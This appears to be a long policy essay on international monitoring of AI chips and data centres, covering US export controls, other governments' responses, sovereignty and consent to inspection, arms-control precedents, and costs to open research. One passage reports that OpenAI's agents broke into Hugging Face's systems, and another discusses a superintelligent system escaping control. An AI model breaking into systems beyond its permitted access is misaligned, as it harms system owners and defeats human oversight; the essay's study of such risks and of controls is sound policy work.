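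The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Reports differ on how far they got. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the defence bill already included the Act. On 23 November, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) described chip restrictions in the Senate as only a proposed amendment and said the House's version had nothing comparable.

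People who spoke anonymously to Eastland said that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the negotiators needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. In early December the Act was therefore likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

The negotiators also agreed to include two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines, including those of ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments over restricting sales to China. If the allies didn't agree, the United States would impose controls on their companies.

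### How other governments have responded

China was suspicious of American chips well before the new rule. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking, and claims that the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. The regulator didn't publish evidence of either, but a law that requires tracking will make such denials less reassuring, which is a problem for any treaty that relies on monitoring built into American chips.

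The dispute over Huawei was even sharper. In May 2025 BIS announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, then softened this to a warning about the risks. BIS suspected that the chips depended on American technology. China's commerce ministry complained that the United States was interfering even with how Chinese companies used Chinese-made chips inside China, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025).

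China's response to the November rule was similar. Its foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so these reports are good evidence of the government's position but not of its merits.

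Malaysia decided to cooperate, and since July 2025 it has required a permit to send powerful American AI chips out of the country. The government expects to put a bill before parliament in 2027 that would make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. Data centres would have to declare only chips under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The law would in effect create a national chip registry whose scope depends on American rules.

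Even so, Malaysia lacks basic information about the chips on its own territory. On 1 December its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's buyers. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." American licensing officials will judge Malaysia partly on how well it enforces its controls, so they have good reason to share what they know.

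Singapore has been more careful to distinguish cooperating with American controls from being bound by them. In 2025 a minister told parliament that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that Singapore doesn't enforce foreign controls, but said it could help American officials carry out checks. The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that it had already done so in June 2025, when BIS inspected a cloud company's equipment and documents there. Because Singapore agreed to the inspection, it was much less intrusive than one imposed by the United States would have been.

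European governments want to depend less on American technology. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", large data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. These would give European researchers more computing power under European ownership, but American export law would still apply if Nvidia supplied the chips. To avoid that, Europe would need its own chips and probably its own manufacturing technology, which would take much longer. The new rule may encourage some data centre companies to look for other suppliers sooner. One Malaysian analyst expects cloud companies to buy from a wider range of chipmakers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026).

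### Can a seller set whatever conditions it likes?

The simplest defence of the American rules is that a seller may choose its customers and set conditions of sale. Johari accepts this. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* quotes him as saying, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip." Nobody is entitled to an H100, and governments have long restricted what buyers may do with exported weapons. If Malaysia can refuse the chips, it keeps its sovereignty when it accepts them on American terms.

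This is a good defence of licences for new sales, but it is less convincing for chips that somebody has already bought. A company that bought chips to serve Chinese customers may have acted legally, yet a rule made after the purchase now requires it to get a foreign government's permission to continue. The company knew that American export rules applied to its chips and might change, but that doesn't mean it agreed to every change.

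The defence also depends on customers being able to buy elsewhere. Nvidia sells most of the world's data centre graphics processors, and BIS has warned that using chips from Huawei, the best-known Chinese alternative, risks breaking American law. A seller's claim that customers are free to refuse its terms is much weaker when it also discourages them from buying from a competitor. The United States can reply that Huawei's chips depend on American technology and that its conditions apply wherever that technology is used. But with each step down the supply chain, those conditions look less like terms of sale and more like ordinary laws made for foreigners.

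The defence also doesn't cover punishing countries for their own laws. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider restricting imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The United States can decline to sell chips to Thailand as any seller could, but refusing to buy Thai goods because Thailand won't police American rules would put pressure on its government. How much pressure is compatible with consent is a question for the theory of sovereignty, but the threat makes Malaysia's willingness to comply weaker evidence of agreement.

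The motive for the controls also matters, even though a government can do the right thing for commercial or strategic reasons. American officials and lawmakers mostly defend the controls as a way to stay ahead of China, and the January policy allows some sales in return for a 25 per cent payment, which doesn't make the chips any safer. Officials could correctly say that the H200 is less dangerous than newer chips, but then it's odd that renting 750 of them in Malaysia requires a licence.

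So the argument from irreversible catastrophe gives these rules only limited support. Keeping chips from Chinese companies might reduce the danger if it gave American developers time to be more careful, but the November rule doesn't require them to use the time that way. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and the rule exempts the leading developers, so it doesn't address most of the risk that somebody will lose control of a very powerful AI system.

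The unequal burden is the easiest fault to fix. American companies in the five listed countries can receive chips without a licence, while their local competitors need one. The Business Times reports that analysts expect this to shift Malaysia's data centre business towards American companies. The exemption has a security rationale, because the United States can investigate and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. It is also only partial, since American companies that run foreign data centres still need a licence to give Chinese customers computing power above the threshold.

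But if monthly reports are a reason to trust an American company, they should also be some reason to trust a Singaporean company that files them. BIS could offer the same exemption to any company that submitted the same reports and accepted audits, perhaps with its own government taking part. According to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, the two countries have agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, and this work might lead to a similar exemption.

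## State sovereignty and consent to inspection

A host's consent makes an inspection much less of an intrusion, as the American inspection in Singapore illustrates. Supporters of a chip treaty can therefore mostly answer the objection from legal sovereignty by getting governments to sign, but signatures are a weaker answer to objections based on other senses of sovereignty.

### What a state can lose

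*Legal independence* is a state's right to keep other governments' authority out of its territory. Max Huber, arbitrating a dispute over the island of Palmas in 1928, defined it as the right to exercise the functions of a state in a territory "to the exclusion of any other State".

*Effective control* is a state's practical ability to govern what happens in its territory. Malaysia has the legal right to regulate its data centres, but it has limited control over them while its trade minister doesn't know who is importing AI chips.

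*Popular self-government* is a people's right to choose its laws and rulers. North Korea's government has legal independence and effective control, but its people don't govern themselves.

Monitoring affects these differently:

| | Legal independence | Effective control | Popular self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection under a treaty | Intact, if the state was free to refuse | Slightly reduced, sometimes increased | Intact, if voters can reject the treaty |
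| Imposed inspection | Infringed | Reduced while it lasts | Infringed, where the people had any |
| Foreign power to disable chips | Infringed, unless the state agreed | Greatly reduced, even with agreement | Reduced, because a foreign official can block any policy that needs the chips |

Inspection can increase a government's control because the government learns what is on its own territory. Remote disabling reduces that control. A government can expel an inspector it regrets admitting, but it can do little about a licence server in another country.

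### The argument from consent

The classic legal statement of the argument comes from a case about a canal. In 1921 Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamer carrying munitions bound for Poland, through the Kiel Canal. A peace treaty required Germany to keep the canal open, but Germany claimed that this couldn't override its sovereign right to stay neutral. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice disagreed, because the right to make binding agreements is itself "an attribute of State sovereignty". Applied to data centres, the reasoning goes:

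1. A sovereign state may decide who exercises authority on its territory.
2. When it agrees to admit inspectors, it is making such a decision.
3. Exercising a right doesn't violate it.
4. So inspection under a treaty doesn't violate sovereignty.

This is a good argument about legal independence. A state that could never bind itself would be less free, since nobody would make a deal with it. But the leading precedent for consent, the *Wimbledon* case, involved the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed after the Allies threatened to resume the war.

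The law has changed since then. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an illegal threat or use of force. Many developing countries wanted the article to cover economic pressure too. The conference that drafted the convention added only a non-binding declaration condemning such pressure.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a small state joins a chip inspection agreement to avoid losing access to chips. Its consent is legally valid because nobody threatened it with military force. Whether it consented in any morally important sense depends on what it was entitled to if it refused. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1969 that a proposal is a threat, not an offer, if refusing would leave someone worse off than in the normal or morally expected course of events. By this test, a country that has never had AI chips and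 would get some by joining has received an offer, but a country whose hospitals already depend on chips, and would get no more spare parts for them if it refused, has received something closer to a threat.

The MIRI draft is somewhere in between. Scher and colleagues expect benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure to attract most countries, with economic sanctions where "stronger incentives" prove necessary. Countries that didn't join could still rent monitored chips over the internet, which makes refusal bearable and a signature more meaningful as consent. But the members would control nearly the whole supply, so a country that disliked the terms would struggle to get chips elsewhere.

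If a state refuses consent, inspecting its data centres requires a different justification. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't agreed to it.

**A government consents against its people's wishes.** Under international law, a government's consent generally binds the state even if its people object. Article 46 lets a state escape a treaty that its own law barred it from signing, but only if the violation was obvious and concerned a fundamentally important rule. Voters in a democracy can elect a government that will withdraw, if withdrawal is realistic. Under the MIRI draft, the new government would first have to surrender or destroy its large clusters, so an election would change much less than usual. People under a dictatorship have no such remedy, and their government may welcome a registry that shows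 who is using computing power.

**Future generations have not consented to inspections**, but they haven't consented to any other treaty or constitution either, so this objection is decisive only if it also rules out all lasting law. They would also have no choices if AI killed everyone. The objection does support expiry dates. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested that every law should lapse after 19 years, when a new generation would be in the majority. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a milder version, an initial term of 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

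### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried to inspect dangerous technology before, and their agreements and drafts show who could refuse what. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect other atomic activities. Under his plan, no state could have used a veto to escape punishment for violations.

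The plan drew on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal. They had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because peaceful and military work were too similar and rival governments would always suspect each other. They reasoned that international ownership would simplify the problem, since any private uranium plant would be illegal regardless of what it was used for.

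The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, and objected that an authority with such powers would interfere in its internal affairs. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not pass the Security Council over a Soviet veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

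Stalin might have rejected any plan, but the question of who concedes first is a serious problem for AI too. A country that is behind has little reason to open its data centres while the leader keeps its advantage, and the leader has little reason to give up that advantage before it can inspect them. International ownership of large data centres would reduce the need to search through other people's secrets, but it would take far more control away from states than inspection would.

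### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none is missing. The agency aims to notice promptly if anyone diverts a "significant quantity", such as eight kilograms of plutonium.

The IAEA's 1972 model agreement protects the host in several ways. A government can reject individual inspectors. The agency may ask only for the information it needs, and inspectors must examine especially sensitive design information in the host country without taking it away. The same rule could apply to an AI model's parameters, but the risk would be greater because a thief could use a stolen copy immediately, while someone who stole reactor plans would still have to build the reactor.

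These inspections concentrated on declared material, and Iraq exploited this in the 1980s by running a secret weapons programme partly at a complex that inspectors were visiting. In response, the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. It gives inspectors access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for some buildings on a site they are already visiting. The host can arrange "managed access" to protect commercial or security secrets, but it must still let inspectors resolve their question. The protocol is optional, and more than 140 states have brought it into force.

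A state can refuse nuclear inspections at several points. It can decline the Additional Protocol or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in 1993, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The five recognised nuclear powers don't have to accept safeguards. The United States accepts some voluntarily but can exclude anything of "direct national security significance".

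That exemption would defeat an AI treaty if the United States and China used it for military data centres, since a secret project would naturally be in one. The IAEA's technical standard is a more encouraging precedent. It requires that tampering leave evidence, and Ansari argues that chip monitoring should meet the same standard because no hardware can be completely tamper-proof against a determined state. He also describes Haydn Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Like the uranium comparison, this analogy works better for counting chips than for checking what they compute.

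### Challenge inspections and the Fourth Amendment

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than nuclear safeguards. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. A 41-member executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority (31 votes). Under the MIRI draft, a single vote from the United States or China would be enough to stop an inspection.

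Inside the site, the host can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention's annex on verification suggests removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computer systems, and letting inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random. A chemical inspector can still take a sample with the computers off, but in a data centre the computers are what inspectors need to examine. Managed access of this kind would work well for counting a random selection of racks but badly for finding out what they had been computing.

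The timing would also have to change. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they enter the site. Traces of a nerve agent can easily survive that long, but an operator who had been training an illegal model would have time to delete the records and switch to a legal workload, such as weather forecasting.

American law adds another obstacle. The Fourth Amendment protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty can't override constitutional rights. The convention accommodates this by letting a host take account of its constitutional obligations, though it must then make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the following if an owner refused entry:

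- for a routine inspection of a declared site, an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge
- for a challenge inspection, a criminal search warrant based on probable cause

A 1998 US law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate barred chemical samples from leaving the country for analysis.

A challenge inspection of an American data centre would face the same difficulty, because the suspicion might come from Chinese intelligence, which wouldn't want to show its evidence to an American judge. Congress could try to treat AI data centres as a "closely regulated" industry, like mining and gun dealing, which officials may inspect without a warrant. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four such industries and declined to add hotels. Routine inspections with administrative warrants look much safer legally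 than surprise visits.

No government requested a challenge inspection during the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments may have feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The right to request an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but an AI treaty should not depend on governments using such a right often.

### The protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required members to declare important laboratories and production plants, admit visitors to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the protocol would endanger "national security and confidential business information" without making it much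 easier to catch violators. The talks collapsed, even though many other governments wanted to finish the protocol.

In this case, a single powerful state refused the entire system before it existed. It complained that a vaccine plant, perhaps even a small one, can produce weapons, and that a visitor could steal a valuable process. Both complaints would also apply to data centres, and an AI company may have even more to lose from one dishonest inspector.

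Chips are easier to track than microbes because they don't reproduce, very few factories can make them, and each has a serial number. The United States might therefore object less strongly to a registry than to workload verification, and a treaty that began with the registry would avoid the part most likely to make it fail.

### Inspection without real consent

After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 (1991) required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. A UN commission and the IAEA could inspect sites that Iraq declared and others that the commission chose. Resolution 707 demanded access to "any and all" areas, facilities, equipment and records. Iraq formally accepted the terms, but it had just lost a war and was under sanctions.

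Iraq had no right to refuse inspections, but it obstructed them. In September 1991 it kept a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors wouldn't hand back documents about its nuclear programme. The inspections still worked surprisingly well. They uncovered the nuclear programme, destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons, and eventually forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons.

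The UN inspections in Iraq also went wrong in ways that matter for data centres. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN commission to spy on Iraq's security services. An inspector with access to foreign computers would be even more useful to a spy agency. When inspectors returned in 2002, Iraq couldn't prove that it had no hidden weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. A government that had lost the records of a few thousand chips might also be unable to prove that it wasn't hiding them.

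No coalition could impose such a regime on the United States or China. Coalitions can force inspection only on weak states, and most of the world's AI chips are in stronger ones.

### Would a treaty fix the leaders' lead?

Many governments would object more to who runs the inspections than to inspection itself. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would give up America's technological lead. But the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset of AI supercomputers, and a halt would leave all other countries with roughly the 10 per cent they have now.

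The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives poorer countries good reason to be suspicious. It recognised five nuclear powers and barred other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its government, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

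Similar resentment is already visible in AI diplomacy. In November 2026 a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the text opposes monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing nations (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). Russia has its own reasons for promoting this, but dozens of other states also voted for it. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives (cited in Mills, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, 2026).

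The usual reply is that the other countries would get a share of the computing power and a vote. The existing plans are more generous with computing power than with votes. Plan A offers observers data centres and a share of the wealth, but no real vote. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council expand, with priority for states that have significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". That might eventually admit the Netherlands, which has ASML, but it wouldn't do much for Kenya, whose people would be in just as much danger from superintelligence.

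Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly. This is a good reason not to give 193 governments a veto each, but it doesn't justify giving most of them no say. One compromise would let the United States and China tighten the limits on their own, but require support from a majority of other members to loosen them. Those members have a claim to a say in loosening the limits because they would share the risk.

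The value of a country's share of computing power also depends on who can take it away. A data centre in Nairobi that the US government can switch off is better than none, but it doesn't give Kenya much independence.

Still, the objection is weaker if the alternative is an uncontrolled race. Kenya would have no vote in that race either, and the leaders' advantage would probably grow. An unfair treaty could be better for most countries than no treaty, which is a reason to sign it while demanding better terms.

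### Coercing states that stay out

Scher and colleagues believe a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A single determined holdout could therefore defeat the purpose of the halt.

The best argument for coercion is that sovereignty has never included a right to endanger other states. In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a Canadian metal plant damaged crops in Washington State, and in 1941 a tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind to another. If an uncontrolled AI system could kill people in countries that never agreed to the risk, the state hosting it can't dismiss those countries' complaints as interference in its internal affairs.

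That alone does not entitle those countries to go in and stop it. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain later swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths, because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. But the court also ruled that the British sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty, despite Albania's own wrongdoing.

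Self-defence is the main exception. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend it to attacks that are about to happen. The traditional test, from an 1837 British raid on the American steamer *Caroline*, requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run falls far short of this test because it isn't an attack, the danger may be months away, and the developer probably hopes that nothing will go wrong.

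Supporters can reply that the test assumes people can see the danger coming and survive it. If a superintelligent system could permanently escape control soon after its training, there might be no later chance to act. Scher and colleagues add that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far above the risks that governments tolerate from nuclear power. If someone really knew that a foreign project had a one in ten chance of killing everybody, it would be hard to insist on waiting for an armed attack.

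But nobody is likely to know this. Critics of preventive force point to its record. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that it pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. The intelligence used to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq was wrong. Judging a foreign AI project would be harder, because even its developers may not know what the model can do until they test it.

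These objections apply more strongly to some forms of pressure than to others. Refusing to sell chips to a state that refuses to join is much easier to defend than bombing its data centres, because governments can lift a mistaken embargo but can't undo a mistaken war. The MIRI draft's least defensible provision lets one member attack without the council's prior approval.

Authorisation by the Security Council would be better. UN members have already agreed, in Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the council's decisions, so even an unwilling target has consented to the procedure. The council could authorise force against almost any small country that built dangerous AI, but not against the United States or China, the two countries most likely to build it, because both are permanent members with vetoes.

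### Diplomacy in late 2026

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue about AI, which the American side calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. This is much more modest than mutual inspection. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date, and it was still unclear which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

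Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to notify each other of incidents, but not to agree on comprehensive governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, says each government would first need its own rules requiring AI companies to report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

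In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). This could be useful groundwork for a treaty, since its inspectors would need tests that both governments trusted. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision by AI, but he didn't describe any way to check this.

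The United States and China still disagree about international control. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). China wants the UN to have a central role, a position its foreign ministry repeated, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In July it also launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026). Supporting the UN in general is much easier than opening Chinese data centres to foreign inspectors, so China's position isn't strong evidence that it would accept a chip treaty.

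The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts, and an annual dialogue on AI governance, but no inspectors. In September the panel examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. If the Security Council took that view, it could claim much stronger powers over AI, subject to the same vetoes.

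The proposal closest to an inspectorate came from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, were the first to sign. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Stubb would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but told Politico he would leave the form open so that nobody rejected it merely for being under the UN.

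The call isn't binding and doesn't mention chips. The United States, China, Britain and France weren't among its first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, give some idea of the likely pace. In November, after more than a decade of discussions, governments agreed to continue until 2028 without committing to binding rules, as Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

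Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.

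## What monitoring would cost open scientific inquiry

A government that signs a chip treaty limits its researchers' freedom as well as its own. How much freedom researchers lose depends on the rules, which could range from requiring a form before a large computation to banning the teaching of certain methods.

### Four restrictions that people run together

Open inquiry combines four freedoms: to ask a question, to run the experiment, to publish the findings, and to share materials such as code, data and trained models. Proposals for controlling AI contain four kinds of restriction, which affect these freedoms differently:

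| | Ask | Experiment | Publish | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting large computations | Free | Free, after some paperwork | Free | Free |
| Capping computations | Free | Lost above the cap | Free | Free |
| Forbidding certain research | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Forbidding the release of model weights (a model's trained parameters) | Free | Free for the developer, limited for outsiders | Free | Lost for weights |

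An argument for one restriction may not support another. Requiring laboratories to report very large training runs is reasonable, but that doesn't justify banning papers about training. Calling a reporting rule "censorship" is also an exaggeration. A cap on the size of training runs is more serious, because scientists could still publish theories about larger models but nobody could test them.

### Why researchers should be free

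Publishing research lets other researchers find its mistakes. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published measurements suggesting that a developer with more computing power should use most of it to make models larger. Because this advice was public, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind could correct it in 2022, when they found that it undervalued data. Their model Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size, after training on more text with the same amount of computation.

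In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described the ethos behind this kind of correction as four norms: scientists should judge claims without regard to who makes them, treat findings as common property, put truth before private gain, and test every claim sceptically. Scientists often fall short of these norms, but a ban on publication would make it illegal to treat findings as common property and much harder to test claims.

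International law partly protects open scientific inquiry. Under Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), governments promise to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research" and recognise everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. Article 4 allows limits only if they are set by law, compatible with the nature of the right, and intended solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. China has ratified the covenant. The United States has signed but never ratified it, so only one of the two governments that would run a chip treaty is fully bound.

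Open inquiry also gives the public power over developers, who have an interest in being believed when they say their models are safe. But much of the evidence outsiders would need to check those claims is already secret. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. Companies can keep their methods to themselves, so a treaty that restricted publication would make a fairly closed field more closed.

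### Why some limits may be justified

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that no one has a right to pursue research that would predictably harm already disadvantaged people. His main example is research into supposed inborn differences between races or sexes. Prejudice leads people to overrate evidence of inequality, so even weak results can do damage, while evidence of equality changes few minds. Kitcher concludes that scientists may have a duty not to do such research. But he opposes a legal ban, because it would let bigots claim that the authorities were hiding the truth.

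Both parts of this argument apply to AI. A researcher's curiosity doesn't outweigh a serious chance of killing people, and a government that suppressed AI research would make some people doubt its evidence of danger. But the harm that worries Kitcher comes from what people believe. A ban on AI research could work even if it persuaded nobody, because an AI system could be dangerous regardless of anyone's beliefs about it.

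Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper, the standard account of dangerous knowledge, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The danger can come from detailed data, such as the genome of a deadly virus, or from a general idea. Model weights are a hazard of the first kind, and a new training method is one of the second. Bostrom also warned of attention hazards, where pointing out a danger draws malicious people's attention to it. An official list of prohibited AI research could create this kind of hazard.

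In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could help to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. German physicists measured graphite themselves, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German programme. Still, the case shows how secrecy can protect people, because publication might have led the Germans to correct their mistake.

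Biologists already work under legal limits. American laboratories must register to possess certain dangerous pathogens, and their staff need security checks. From 2014 to 2017 the American government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on experiments of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy.

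Restricting publication has been harder. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu capable of spreading through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out the methods, then reversed its advice the next year, and both papers appeared.

These rules mostly control materials and public money. The research ban in the MIRI draft treaty would go further by covering privately funded work and forbidding people to teach or publish prohibited methods. Scher and colleagues also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to guidelines that prohibited some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But the biologists set those limits themselves, for experiments they could describe precisely.

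### Who would cross the thresholds

Most academics have far too few chips to break the MIRI draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting computing power. Even if all four were H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would take 72 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which the draft requires approval, and 20 years to reach 10^24. Four A100s, an older chip that is still common in universities, would take nearly eight months to reach the lower threshold.

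A whole university could cross it much sooner. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 graphics processors for every 1,000 active users, with the A100 as the mainstay. If all 355 were A100s, they would equal about 110 H100s, or seven times the draft's limit for an unregistered cluster. Running a single job, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in under three days and 10^24 in about nine months.

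German universities would also have to register some machines. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 academic computing clusters. Many rely on ordinary processors, which the draft mostly doesn't cover, but five built around graphics processors are among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and would almost certainly exceed the limit. Twelve clusters already require most users to submit a proposal for peer review, so their users are used to asking permission, but they don't have to ask a foreign government.

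The rules may affect small private laboratories more than the typical professor. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000 and one of 10^24 about $1.4 million. A start-up could easily afford the first, but under the draft it would need both American and Chinese approval even for a run this small. Officials could reduce delays by approving routine jobs in advance, and the draft lets them presume that certain activities are safe.

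Nobody knows how many academic projects would need approval. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers on language technology and found that only 38.5 per cent reported both the type and number of graphics processors used. A duty to report computations might help science, since other researchers need this information to repeat an experiment.

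But paperwork is a heavier burden at universities with little administrative support, where, as Allen and Taufer point out, researchers have to do the administration themselves. The United States already helps such universities by giving their researchers remote access to shared computers, and a treaty could extend this to anyone whose cluster had to move. If a treaty provided neither the computers nor staff to handle applications, it would mostly hurt people who pose almost no danger.

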